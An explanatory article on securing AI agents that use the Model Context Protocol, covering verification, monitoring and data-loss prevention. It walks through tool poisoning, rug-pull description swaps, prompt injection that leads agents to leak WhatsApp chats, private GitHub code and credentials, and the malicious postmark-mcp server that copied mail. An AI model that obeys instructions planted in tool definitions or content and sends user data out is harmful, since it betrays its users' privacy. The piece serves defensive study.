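# Runtime Security Tools for AI Agents: Verifying MCP Servers, Monitoring Calls and Preventing Data Leaks

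## How AI agents call tools, and where a security check can sit

Runtime security tools for AI agents are programs that check which outside services an agent connects to, watch what it does there, and try to keep private data from leaking. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. It reads a request, takes an action, reads the result, and continues. The model only produces text, so to open a file or search a mailbox, it writes a structured request that ordinary software around it carries out. A tool is a function the model can request in this way.

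Agents now reach most of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents it as a replacement for the custom connection that every new data source used to need. With MCP, a developer writes the connection to a database once, and any compatible AI application can use it.

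Use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has grown fast. In July 2026 the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits (SDKs), the libraries programmers use to build MCP software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By late November the figure had passed 700 million, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but tool calls have also risen. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reported that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, though it gave no base number. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), written by two of the project's lead maintainers, counts more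 than 2,500 contributors.

### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It contains the clients, each of which communicates with one server over MCP. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. In an example from the Model Context Protocol project's introduction for developers, a programmer connects Visual Studio Code to the error-tracking service Sentry and then to a server for the files on the programmer's own machine. The editor creates two clients, and the two servers have no channel to each other. The host keeps the full conversation and is supposed to pass each server only what that server needs.

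A server can be local or remote. The client starts a local server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes. A remote server runs on somebody else's computers, and the client reaches it over HTTP. Under Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), messages mean the same thing in both cases, but the risks differ. A local server is often code from the internet, and it may have direct access to the user's system unless it is confined, a danger that Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* covers at length. A remote server has no such direct access, but the user generally cannot inspect its code, and its operator can replace that code at any time.

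### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved. The client has already sent the mail server a `tools/list` request and received a list of tool definitions. Each definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which sets out the arguments that the tool takes. Here is an invented one, in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

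```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send a message from the user's mailbox.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"]
  }
}
```

The host gathers the definitions from all its connected servers into one list and gives that list to the model. About the tools themselves the model has little else to go on. It compares the user's request with the descriptions, picks `send_email` and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the server a tool call (some required metadata, such as the protocol version, is missing here for brevity):

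```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
      "body": "Friday's meeting is now at 3 pm."
    }
  }
}
```

The server then logs in to the mail service with its own credentials, typically an access token that the user granted during set-up, and sends the message. The mail service treats this as an ordinary login. The MCP project's security guidance forbids servers to accept tokens meant for anyone else, so the mail token is normally separate from whatever the client uses to reach the server.

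Finally, the server returns a result, such as "Message sent", and the host adds it to the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output. The agent may then stop or call another tool. If the tool had read mail instead of sending it, the result would have been other people's messages, and the host would have added them to the context in the same way.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not force a host to ask the user before calling a tool. Its rules for tools recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the arguments before sending them, to avoid data leaks. Both are marked "SHOULD", which in technical standards means a recommendation. The specification's front page has a non-binding, lower-case "must" for hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool; the page gives such words their binding sense only in capitals.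 According to the same page, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Consent and tool safety therefore depend on whoever builds the host and the server, and a host that never asks the user can still comply with the protocol.

The list of tools can also change after the user has approved a server. If the server announces a change, the client fetches the new definitions and the host passes them to the model, even mid-conversation. Servers are encouraged but not required to announce changes. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, reports that in many deployments a server the user already trusts can gain new abilities without fresh approval. Security researchers often use the term "rug pull" for the malicious version, in which a server is harmless when the user approves it and later changes its definitions or code.

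### How data leaks without a break-in

A language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document, to get the agent to follow them. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP does not mark the boundary between instructions and content. Whatever a tool returns enters the context alongside the agent's instructions.

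Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool definition. The instructions can be placed in the description field, which is free text that the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems do not show. They can also be placed in the input schema, which can include a description of each argument. Because the host gives the model the definitions from every connected server, a poisoned tool can do harm without ever running.

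The NSA's guidance describes one such case, in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into fetching the user's WhatsApp messages through the trusted server and handing them over. A careful review at installation would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious server showed a harmless description then and switched it later.

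Shen and colleagues describe a 2025 attack through GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, that did not require a malicious server. A developer's agent read a file that an outsider had planted in a public repository (a project's folder of code), and text in the file directed the agent to take data out of the developer's private repositories. The NSA blames the broad permissions. The user had given the GitHub tools blanket access to read private repositories and write to public ones, so an agent following an outsider's instructions could copy private data into a public repository.

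Nobody stole a password or bypassed a login in either case. The agent used access that its owner had given it, through tools that worked as intended, and each call looked like something the user might have wanted. Traditional access control checks whether a caller may read a particular file or write to a particular folder. Every call here was permitted, but the combination was harmful. An agent is exposed whenever one conversation brings together private data, text from strangers and a tool that can send data out, and most useful assistants soon have all three. Keeping the servers separate does not help much, because data from all of them ends up in the model's context.

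### Before the connection, during the call, on the way out

A security control can act at three points in this sequence. Most commercial products cover one or two of them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) proposes controls at all three, with private registries or gateways for governance, sandboxes for untrusted code, and policy checks and data-loss prevention in the path of the calls.

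**Verification** happens before the host connects to a server. A person or program examines who published the server, what its definitions contain and, where the code is available, what the code does. A registry, the catalogue where clients find servers, can do part of this when it accepts an entry. A scanner, a tool that inspects definitions or code, can do more. Verification takes little effort and stops a bad server before it touches any data, but it covers the server only as it was on the day of the check. It would also have missed the GitHub leak, where the server was genuine and the hostile text arrived later, inside a document.

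**Monitoring** happens while the agent makes its calls, usually at a gateway, a proxy between agents and servers that can log, allow, change or block each call. The July 2026 revision of MCP made this somewhat easier by requiring HTTP requests to carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so a gateway can block a forbidden tool without reading the message body. The arguments, where a leak would usually be, still travel in the body by default. Local servers are harder to cover because their messages pass between two processes on one machine, have no headers, and don't reach a gateway on the network unless an administrator reroutes them. For any server, a gateway can monitor only the call and its result. Anything the server does in between over its own internet connection is not MCP traffic, so detecting it requires monitoring the server process itself.

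**Data-loss prevention** (DLP) software checks data that is about to leave. It recognises sensitive material, such as card numbers or documents labelled "confidential", and stops it from going where policy forbids. Companies have used DLP on email and web traffic for years, but Shen and colleagues note that network-level DLP often does not inspect the contents of MCP messages. Egress control limits the network destinations that a program may reach. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy or a DLP product for connections from an MCP environment to the outside. Either would help against a server that sends data to an unknown address, but in the GitHub case the data went to GitHub, which any software company would have on its approved list. Content matching can also miss secrets that pass through an agent, because a model can summarise or translate them on request and the new wording may not match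 any pattern. Information-flow control has drawn interest because it labels data by origin and enforces rules on where the labelled data may go, even if its wording changes.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Many of these controls are detectors, and two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real attacks or leaks that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a monitor checks 10 tool calls that leak data and 1,000 that are harmless. If it flags 9 of the leaks and 20 of the harmless calls, its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 2%.

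However, 20 of the 29 alarms are false, and leaks in real traffic are likely to be far rarer than one in a hundred calls. With the same 10 leaks among 100,000 harmless calls, the same detector raises 2,000 false alarms and 9 true ones, so only about one alarm in 220 is real. People who face that many warnings tend to stop reading them. If a control blocks calls outright, a 2% false-positive rate means that one legitimate call in fifty fails, which is enough to make an agent hard to use on long tasks with dozens of calls.

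Recall can also overstate protection, because vendors measure it on a fixed set of known attacks, while a real attacker can reword a failed attempt and try again. If a detector misses one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through at least once. A published recall figure means little without the false-positive rate and a description of the test attacks, especially whether the people who wrote them knew how the detector worked.

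## The postmark-mcp package: a mail server that began copying messages

Postmark is a service that companies use to send automated mail such as invoices and password resets. In September 2025 a developer published an MCP server for it, named `postmark-mcp`, on npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. For about fifteen releases, the server only let an AI assistant send mail through a Postmark account. The next release added a line of code that sent a blind copy (BCC) of outgoing messages to an outside address. Named recipients cannot see a blind copy. Koi, the security company that reported the change, called the package the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

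The package did not come from Postmark. The company had a genuine server on GitHub, but said afterwards that it had not published that server on npm before the incident. Koi concluded that the developer had taken the genuine code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, an early analysis by the security company Snyk, left open whether someone had broken into Postmark's repository. Postmark denied any involvement and said its services were unaffected.

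A quick look at the developer would not have raised suspicion. Koi found a software engineer with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects, and The Hacker News (2025) counted 31 other npm packages from the same account. Checking whether Postmark itself had published the package would have been a better test.

### Dates, downloads and guesses

Snyk dates the first release, 1.0.0, to 15 September 2025 and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September. The copying began with 1.0.16, which The Hacker News also dates to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, lists the same version. Koi wrote to the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Existing installations kept running and copying mail.

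These dates cast doubt on Koi's account that the tool had become part of developers' daily work. Postmark also says the attacker built trust over 15 versions, but the attacker released them over about two days. Hardly anyone can have come to rely on the package in that time, though the long list of releases may have made it look well maintained.

The size of the damage is mostly guesswork, as Koi admits. Koi took 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 copied messages a day. Only the download figure was measured. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life of about ten days, so Koi's "weekly" figure is close to the total. Some of those downloads were of clean versions, and some may have been by automated systems or by one person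 downloading twice. Koi, Snyk and Postmark did not publish a count of copied messages or name a victim.

In the full code of version 1.0.18, which Snyk published, the hidden recipient appears in the ordinary `sendEmail` tool but not in the separate tool for template-based mail. Koi's description of what was stolen as "every email" is therefore also a little too broad, though messages sent with `sendEmail` were copied in full, including attachments.

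### Nothing unusual in the call

Snyk's listing also shows why neither the agent nor its user could have noticed the copying. The input schema of `sendEmail` has fields for a recipient, a subject, a body and a few optional items, but none for a blind copy. The agent filled in the fields correctly, so a host that displayed every argument before sending, as the protocol recommends, would have displayed a normal email. The server added the extra recipient after the call arrived and passed the message to Postmark, which delivered it to both addresses. The server then returned a confirmation with the message's ID, intended recipient and subject.

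The attack involved no prompt injection and the model followed its user's instructions throughout, so training the model to resist hostile text would not have stopped it. A gateway between the agent and the server would have logged the same harmless-looking request and reply.

### The WhatsApp demonstration

The WhatsApp attack that the NSA's guidance later described also relied on a change after approval, but a different kind of change. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) reported the attack in April, five months before the Postmark incident. The company's researchers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and their malicious server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

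The user approved a description that was one harmless sentence. From the server's second start onwards, the description contained instructions for the agent to redirect messages sent with the WhatsApp server's tool to the attacker's number and include the user's earlier chats. The agent complied and sent whatever chat history it had already loaded through WhatsApp itself. It did not have to call the fact-of-the-day tool for the attack to work.

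Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The stolen chats were past the right-hand edge of the text box, so the user would have had to scroll to see them. Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the server only supplied text.

### What a hash of the definitions detects

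Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published a week earlier, had proposed a defence based on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. When a user approves a server, the client can store a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema. It recomputes the hashes whenever it fetches the list of tools, and if any have changed, it stops and asks the user for approval again. Invariant Labs built this comparison into its scanner, MCP-Scan, as "Tool Pinning".

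The method works against the WhatsApp attack. The approved description and the later one are different texts, so their hashes differ, and the client doesn't need to judge whether the new text is hostile. Rashidi (2026) showed in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that instructions written in certain invisible characters reach the model intact but don't appear in the approval window. Adding such instructions would still change a hash of the raw data.

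Hashing the tool's definition would not have detected the change in `postmark-mcp`. Snyk compared the clean version 1.0.15 with the malicious 1.0.18, and the notable difference was a hidden recipient, added in the code that runs after a call arrives. The tool's name, description and schema stayed the same, so the hash did too. Recording the version number that the server reported to its clients would not have helped either, because release 1.0.18 still reported 1.0.0.

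The gap is general, because a definition is the publisher's claim about what the code does, and nothing in the protocol ties the claim to the code. Shen and colleagues list several forms of change after approval: a swapped description, a backdoor behind an unchanged interface, a compromised dependency, a server address that starts to point somewhere else, and gradual drift through small changes. Of these, only the swapped description is certain to alter the hash. A hash check would also miss the attack in Invariant Labs' second experiment, where the researchers installed no malicious server and sent the victim a WhatsApp message with instructions that got the agent to leak the victim's contacts. This attack took more careful wording than the first, but no definition changed.

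Even where hashing applies, the client has to do it at the right moments. In August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) described a live campaign that used the same idea as the WhatsApp demonstration. The server offered text formatting and summaries, counted each client's tool calls, and after the third call began to return definitions that steered the agent towards passwords and access keys. A check at start-up would have missed this change. The server also changed its prompts, which are ready-made instructions offered alongside its tools, so hashing only the tools would have covered only part of the attack. Freezing the server's code would not have helped, because the hostile text was in the code from the start. The attacker tried to add the server to 23 software projects within 74 minutes, and none had merged the change when Fogel reviewed them.

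Clients don't have to make the comparison. Rashidi tried eight ways of delivering hostile text through a server's metadata, including swapping a definition after approval, and the protocol did not force a new approval in any of them. Client makers can still choose to ask the user, but this adds interruptions because honest developers also reword their descriptions.

### Checks that could have caught the mail copy

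**Reviewing each release** would have caught the change most directly. Comparing version 1.0.16 with its predecessor would have shown a stranger's email address in a very short list of changes. Koi says its software flagged the release automatically because the package's behaviour had changed. Reviewing every release is a lot of work, because `postmark-mcp` may have had up to 18 updates in three days, judging by its version numbers, and a company may run dozens of servers.

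Docker, which maintains a catalogue of MCP servers, splits this work between AI and people. Each server update arrives as a separate proposal, two AI coding agents examine the new code and label its risk, and a person makes the final decision. Reviewers also have to read the code before they install it. Koi reported a second malicious server days after the first. It was a tool for running commands, and it had been clean from 6 September 2025 until an update on 30 September. That update opened a connection to the attacker during installation, so installing the package just to evaluate it gave the attacker control of the machine.

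**Pinning a version** means telling the computer to run one fixed release and ignore newer ones. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would never have run the copying code. Without a pin, automatic updates can install a malicious release without the user asking for it, as Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes for MCP servers in general. But pinning doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious. The clean versions of `postmark-mcp` were current for about two days and the malicious ones for up to eight, so a new user could easily have pinned a malicious one. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, therefore recommends reviewing a package before adopting it, pinning it, and reviewing it again before changing the pinned version.

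Pinning a server to one release also may not fix the versions of its dependencies, the other packages it needs in order to work. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports tests by the network-security company Corelight on a server that its staff had pinned. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies because the launcher kept fetching them afresh, and 23 of the server's 69 packages changed version. The manifest that Snyk printed for `postmark-mcp` has the same weakness, since it allows newer releases of all five direct dependencies.

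Corelight then froze five servers and all their dependencies, and found no drift in 457 starts over two weeks. But frozen code misses security fixes. In one of the five, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day. Corelight's James Lagermann, who ran the tests, has the servers he maintains checked for known flaws every night.

An easier rule is to refuse any package less than two weeks old. This would have kept out `postmark-mcp`, which disappeared after about ten days, but it would also delay urgent fixes, and it relies on somebody else finding the problem first.

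**Egress control**, which restricts where a system can send data, would have failed here. The server had to contact Postmark to do its job, and the hidden recipient was added to that permitted request. Postmark's computers, not the user's, then sent the copy, so blocking the attacker's domain at the company's network boundary, as Snyk advised, would not have stopped it. Content-based data-loss prevention would also have struggled, because the copy contained only text the user had meant to send.

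**Checking the mail itself** would have exposed the leak, since the recipient was the only thing wrong with these messages. Koi and Snyk both told users to search their mail logs for the attacker's domain, which is easy once the domain is known. Before that, a company could have looked for any address that received a copy of everything, or compared the recipients in the agent's tool calls with those in the mail service's records. The second method is precise, but it requires connecting two sets of logs and finds a leak only after the first messages have gone. To block the copies in advance, the mail service, or a proxy that can read requests to it, would have to reject unexpected blind copies. Such a rule causes false alarms in companies that use blind copies, so it best suits those that never do.

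### The same pattern in 2026

The most similar later attack came in August 2026. Sonatype's *Six npm Packages Use Ethereum Transactions to Retrieve Malicious Payloads* reported that attackers appeared to have hijacked three legitimate npm packages, including an MCP server called `@kolbo/mcp`. In version 1.57.1, the attackers added hidden code to the end of an existing file and left the working functions in place. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-13938* (2026), that code ran when the server made its first request to the service behind it, and let the attackers run any program on the user's machine. This was far more serious than copying mail, but as with postmark-mcp, the change was in the code behind the tools.

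In November attackers hijacked the official Python package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, which developers use to build agents, and published two versions that stole logins. The two versions came out within roughly half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). The package is not an MCP server, but it reached users in the same way, as an update to something they already trusted. Unlike `postmark-mcp`, both this package and `@kolbo/mcp` were genuine, so confirming the publisher's identity would not have exposed either.

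## The official MCP Registry and other marketplaces: what a listing proves

The official MCP Registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers. It checks almost nothing except who controls a server's name. The Model Context Protocol project opened it in September 2025, the same month `postmark-mcp` appeared on npm. Its backers include Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, which runs a directory of MCP servers.

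More than a year later, the registry is still in preview. A project timeline that Soria Parra and Delimarsky published on 24 November 2026 lists the preview but no general release. The documentation still has a notice that breaking changes or data resets may occur.

### A catalogue without code

The registry does not hold the servers themselves. According to the Model Context Protocol project, each entry is a small file called `server.json` with the server's name, a description, the place to get it and instructions for starting it. Here is a shortened entry for an invented weather server:

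```json
{
  "name": "io.github.alice/weather-server",
  "description": "Weather forecasts by city.",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "weather-mcp",
      "version": "1.2.0"
    }
  ]
}
```

A client installing this server would download its code from npm. For a remote server, the entry gives a web address instead, and the code stays on the operator's computers. The registry accepts closed-source servers as long as the public can install or reach them.

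The project expects marketplaces to copy the entries in this catalogue, perhaps once an hour, and add their own ratings and security checks. Host applications would then read from the marketplaces rather than directly from the catalogue. GitHub's MCP registry is one such marketplace.

### How a publisher proves a name

A publisher must log in before adding an entry, and the login method determines which names are available. Under the Model Context Protocol project's rules, a publisher who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can publish under `io.github.alice/`. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation, such as a company's shared account, can publish under the organisation's name. Ordinary members used to have this right, but the project withdrew it to stop them from overwriting the organisation's servers.

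A company may prefer a name based on its web domain, such as `com.example/`. To use one, it generates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them, either in the domain's DNS records (the public settings that direct traffic to the domain) or in a file at a fixed address on its website. At login, the company's software signs a timestamp with the other, private key, and the registry checks the signature against the published key. Only someone who can change the domain's records or website can set this up. The signature does not cover the server's code.

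The registry also has to connect the name to a package, since otherwise Alice could list a stranger's software as her own. For most package types it looks for the server's name inside the package, where only someone who can publish that package could have put it. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* gives the place for each type:

| Package type | Where the registry looks for the server's name |
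|---|---|
| npm (JavaScript) | The `mcpName` field in `package.json` |
| PyPI (Python), NuGet (.NET), Cargo (Rust) | Text beginning `mcp-name:` in the README file |
| Docker and other container images | An annotation in the image |
| MCPB (a ready-built file on GitHub or GitLab) | No matching name; the download address must contain "mcp" |

An MCPB entry must also include a hash of the file. The registry does not validate the hash, but clients do before installation, so the check should fail if someone has replaced the file since it was listed. The hash cannot show that the original file was safe, because the publisher supplies it.

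For the package types with a matching name, a listing therefore proves that whoever controls the name also controls the package, or has the agreement of someone who does. It does not show what the code does, because the registry never reads it. For the same reason, a publisher's GitHub token does not need access to any repositories.

The `postmark-mcp` package could have passed these checks. Its developer controlled both a GitHub account and the npm package, so by adding one line to `package.json`, they could have listed both the clean and malicious versions under their GitHub account name. They could not have listed the package under Postmark's domain, and a careful user might have noticed that.

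Singh points out in *The State of MCP Registries* that typosquatting is still possible. An attacker picks a name that closely resembles a trusted one, and careless users may not notice the difference. Proof of ownership doesn't prevent this, because the attacker owns the look-alike account or domain.

Control of a genuine server can also pass to someone else. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes the risk when a server's owner deletes or renames the GitHub account that hosts it, because marketplaces may still link to the old location. According to the same study, the marketplace mcp.so may also leak server owners' access tokens, which would let an attacker add malicious content to a harmless server.

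### What the moderators remove

The registry's maintainers can take down entries but have little capacity to search for bad ones, and rely partly on users to report them. The Model Context Protocol project removes illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. It keeps buggy servers, near-copies of other servers and servers with security vulnerabilities. In its policy, the project tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

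When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark its entry as deleted but leave the data available. Each marketplace can then decide whether to drop the server too. Copies that people have already installed are unaffected.

The MCP Registry project leaves code scanning to package registries, such as npm, and to the marketplaces that copy the Registry's entries. npm's scanning did not stop `postmark-mcp`, so the marketplaces' checks matter more.

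### A harmful test server in nine marketplaces

OX Security, which sells code-security software, submitted a harmful test server to 11 MCP marketplaces and published the result in April 2026. Nine accepted it, according to the company's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk*, also from OX, adds that the nine did not review the server and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. OX's summary gives no result for the eleventh marketplace.

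A single submission can show that a marketplace will list a harmful server. GitHub's rejection of one test server is much weaker evidence that its review is good, since it might still accept a better-disguised one. The trial also tested only whether marketplaces would list the server, which does no harm until somebody installs it.

The official registry relies on marketplaces to add the checks it does not make itself, but most of the marketplaces in OX's trial had no check that stopped this server. OX recommended installing servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry.

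### Where the listed servers are

In September 2026, OX published a second study, covering 15,465 listed servers with 5,095 unique hostnames (the internet names of the computers that clients contact). *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) lists three sources for the data: the official registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of Cline, an AI coding tool. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), by OX's research lead, mentions five registries. Neither article explains the difference.

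Of these hostnames, 15.6% led to computers outside the United States. OX counted only 19 in China and 18 in Russia, together under 1% of the total, and a German company may well prefer a server in Frankfurt to one in Virginia. The figure matters mostly to organisations with rules on where their data may go. MCP has no concept of a geographic region, so it can't enforce such rules, and an operator can move a server to another country after a company has approved it.

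The dead hostnames are a clearer security problem. About 117 hostnames, or 2.3% of the total, no longer resolved, meaning a lookup found no computer behind the name. Six of them were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server, and could collect the data in them or reply with poisoned tool definitions.

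The official registry's domain check would not stop such a buyer, who could add a new key to the domain's DNS records and log in as its owner. Six is a tiny share of 5,095, and the danger depends on how many agents still contact those addresses.

Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, used tunnelling services, which let people on the internet reach a program on a personal computer. OX thinks these servers probably run on home networks. Such a server may be legitimate, but few companies would knowingly send it customer data.

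### The dispute over starting local servers

OX's April report also made a much larger claim, that the way MCP starts local servers is a "critical, systemic vulnerability". To start a local server, the client reads a command from its configuration and runs it on the user's machine. Cantina's *mcp stdio code execution risk* traces this in the official Python SDK, which starts whatever program the configuration specifies, using the arguments and environment settings listed there.

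This is what the user wants as long as the user controls the configuration. OX looked for cases where someone else could control it. Some AI frameworks had web interfaces for setting up MCP servers, and in several products a visitor could use these interfaces without logging in and run commands on the host machine. In the code editor Windsurf, hostile text that the agent read could also cause commands to run, without a click from the user. OX says it ran commands on six live platforms. It listed ten affected products, three of which had patches at the time.

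OX also cited 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These totals better reflect how widely people use MCP software than how many machines an attacker could take over. An attacker using this route still has to get a command into the configuration or persuade someone to install a malicious server.

OX asked Anthropic to fix the problem in the protocol. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for keeping untrusted input out of the command. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy is similar. It treats a malicious local server as already able to run any code, because the client has started it as a program, and warns that the connection between client and server "is not a sandbox".

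Other companies gave OX much the same answer, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a security blog post, quotes several. LangChain, which makes an agent framework, said that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. The makers of FastMCP, a library for writing servers, said that the specification calls for starting a program. Cursor pointed out that its users must accept any change to the configuration file. Google called the behaviour a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool, with no fix planned soon. The post treats the similar replies as a sign of poor thinking about threats, though the companies may simply have read the specification the same way.

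Anthropic is right that a local server is a program that a client has to start somehow, and no change to the protocol would make a malicious program safe to run with the user's full access. But this defense doesn't cover OX's strongest cases, in which a stranger supplied the command and the user never chose to install anything. When the same mistake turns up in ten products, the design of the shared library is probably part of the cause. Patching each product also doesn't protect new ones. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, an article from May 2026, lists the patches by product and shows no protocol fix for any of them.

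OX proposed that the official SDKs run only commands on an approved list, or only programs declared in a manifest, but both remedies have limits. An approved list would have to include `npx`, the usual launcher for npm packages, or many ordinary servers would stop working, and `npx` can download and run almost any package. Upsonic, one of the ten products in OX's table, had an approved list that an attacker could bypass through the arguments to `npx` and `npm`. Accepting only declared programs would be stricter, but a user could still install a properly declared malicious server.

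OX has a commercial interest in this dispute. It announced the flaw on the same page as its product features for detecting it, and its article on the September study ended with an invitation to an OX webinar. Outsiders can check the individual flaws, and the affected vendors have patched several of them, but the totals and the judgement that the problem is "systemic" are OX's own.

OX and the MCP project both recommend running local servers, including those chosen from a marketplace, in a sandbox that limits what they can reach, and a listing in the official registry does not provide that sandbox.

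### Company allowlists and private registries

A company can also keep its own list of approved servers and block the rest. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* describes how this worked in Visual Studio Code in November 2025. An administrator enters the address of the company's internal registry in the settings for Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and chooses one of two policies. Under "Allow all", the default, the list is only a recommendation. Under "Registry only", the editor runs only the servers on the list.

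This control was much stronger for remote servers than for local ones. The editor checked a remote server's name and web address against the company's list, but checked only the name of a local server. A developer, malware on the machine, or an agent with permission to edit the configuration file could therefore keep an approved name and change the command behind it. The name check also could not ensure that developers ran the version the company had reviewed.

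GitHub advised companies with strict security requirements to approve only remote servers. This closes the gap in enforcement, but the operator of a remote server can still replace its code without changing the name and address on the list. Enforcement also varied between editors. At that time, Visual Studio, Microsoft's separate programming environment, displayed the approved servers but let developers run any others.

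An allowlist records which servers someone in the company has approved, and it is only as good as the checks behind those approvals. The company also needs its own place to keep the list, because the official registry does not accept servers that only a small group can reach. GitHub suggested using either Microsoft's Azure API Center or a copy of the official registry's open-source code. However, the MCP project says that its code is not designed for self-hosting and that it cannot support companies that host it. The project does publish a common format, and a host application can read any registry that follows it.

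Some private registries and curated catalogues go beyond proof of a name and inspect the servers. JFrog, which sells systems for storing and managing software packages, says its registry scans servers for malicious code and licence problems before they reach developers' machines. In Docker's catalogue, AI agents and a human reviewer examine each update.

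## Cisco's MCP Scanner and its rivals: inspecting a server before use

Cisco offers a free, open-source scanner for MCP servers, aimed at businesses whose developers install servers from public registries. Invariant Labs launched an earlier one, MCP-Scan, in April 2025. Snyk announced its purchase of Invariant Labs that June, according to Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025), and now develops MCP-Scan under the name Agent Scan.

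These tools look for both malicious and flawed servers. A malicious server, such as `postmark-mcp`, is one that somebody built or altered to do harm. A flawed server has an honest author who made a mistake that an outsider can exploit, such as letting a file-reading tool open files outside its own folder. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also treats ordinary software flaws in servers separately from malicious suppliers. A malicious server's description often hides what the code does, while a flawed server's description is usually accurate, because the author doesn't know about the problem. A scanner can therefore be good at finding one kind of server and nearly useless for finding the other.

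### Searching the definitions for patterns

The simplest check searches a server's tool definitions for suspicious text. Cisco's scanner does this with YARA, a program that malware researchers use to recognise files by patterns in them. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) lists the ten sets of rules that come with version 4.8.1, including those for tool poisoning, credential harvesting and SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query). The check needs no account or outside service, so a company can run it automatically whenever a server changes.

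Pattern matching easily produces false alarms and is easy to evade. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* for MCP-Scan includes a warning, one level below a confirmed issue, for descriptions that contain words such as "Ignore", "crucial" or "important". Many honest developers write "important" in a description, and an attacker who knows the list can choose other words.

MCP-Scan also has a more specific check for descriptions that refer to a tool on another server. This check fits the WhatsApp attack well, but it would have caught the attack only if the scan ran after the server had switched to its hostile description.

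By default, Cisco's scanner also checks whether a tool's description lacks defences against 12 types of attack, according to its documentation, *MCP Scanner*. These include attempts to override instructions or to get around them in another language. Few honest one-line descriptions mention such defences, so a missing defence is weak evidence that a tool is dangerous.

### Asking a language model to judge

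A language model can interpret a description's meaning, so it can detect a hostile instruction in wording that no rule anticipated. Cisco's scanner lets users choose the model, including one that runs on their own computers, and can also send definitions to Cisco's commercial AI Defense service. Snyk's Agent Scan combines local checks with an online service. The *Agent Scan* documentation says that the scanner shares tool names and descriptions with Snyk, which may matter to a company whose internal tools are confidential.

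The judge is itself open to prompt injection, because an attacker can address instructions to it as well as to the agent.

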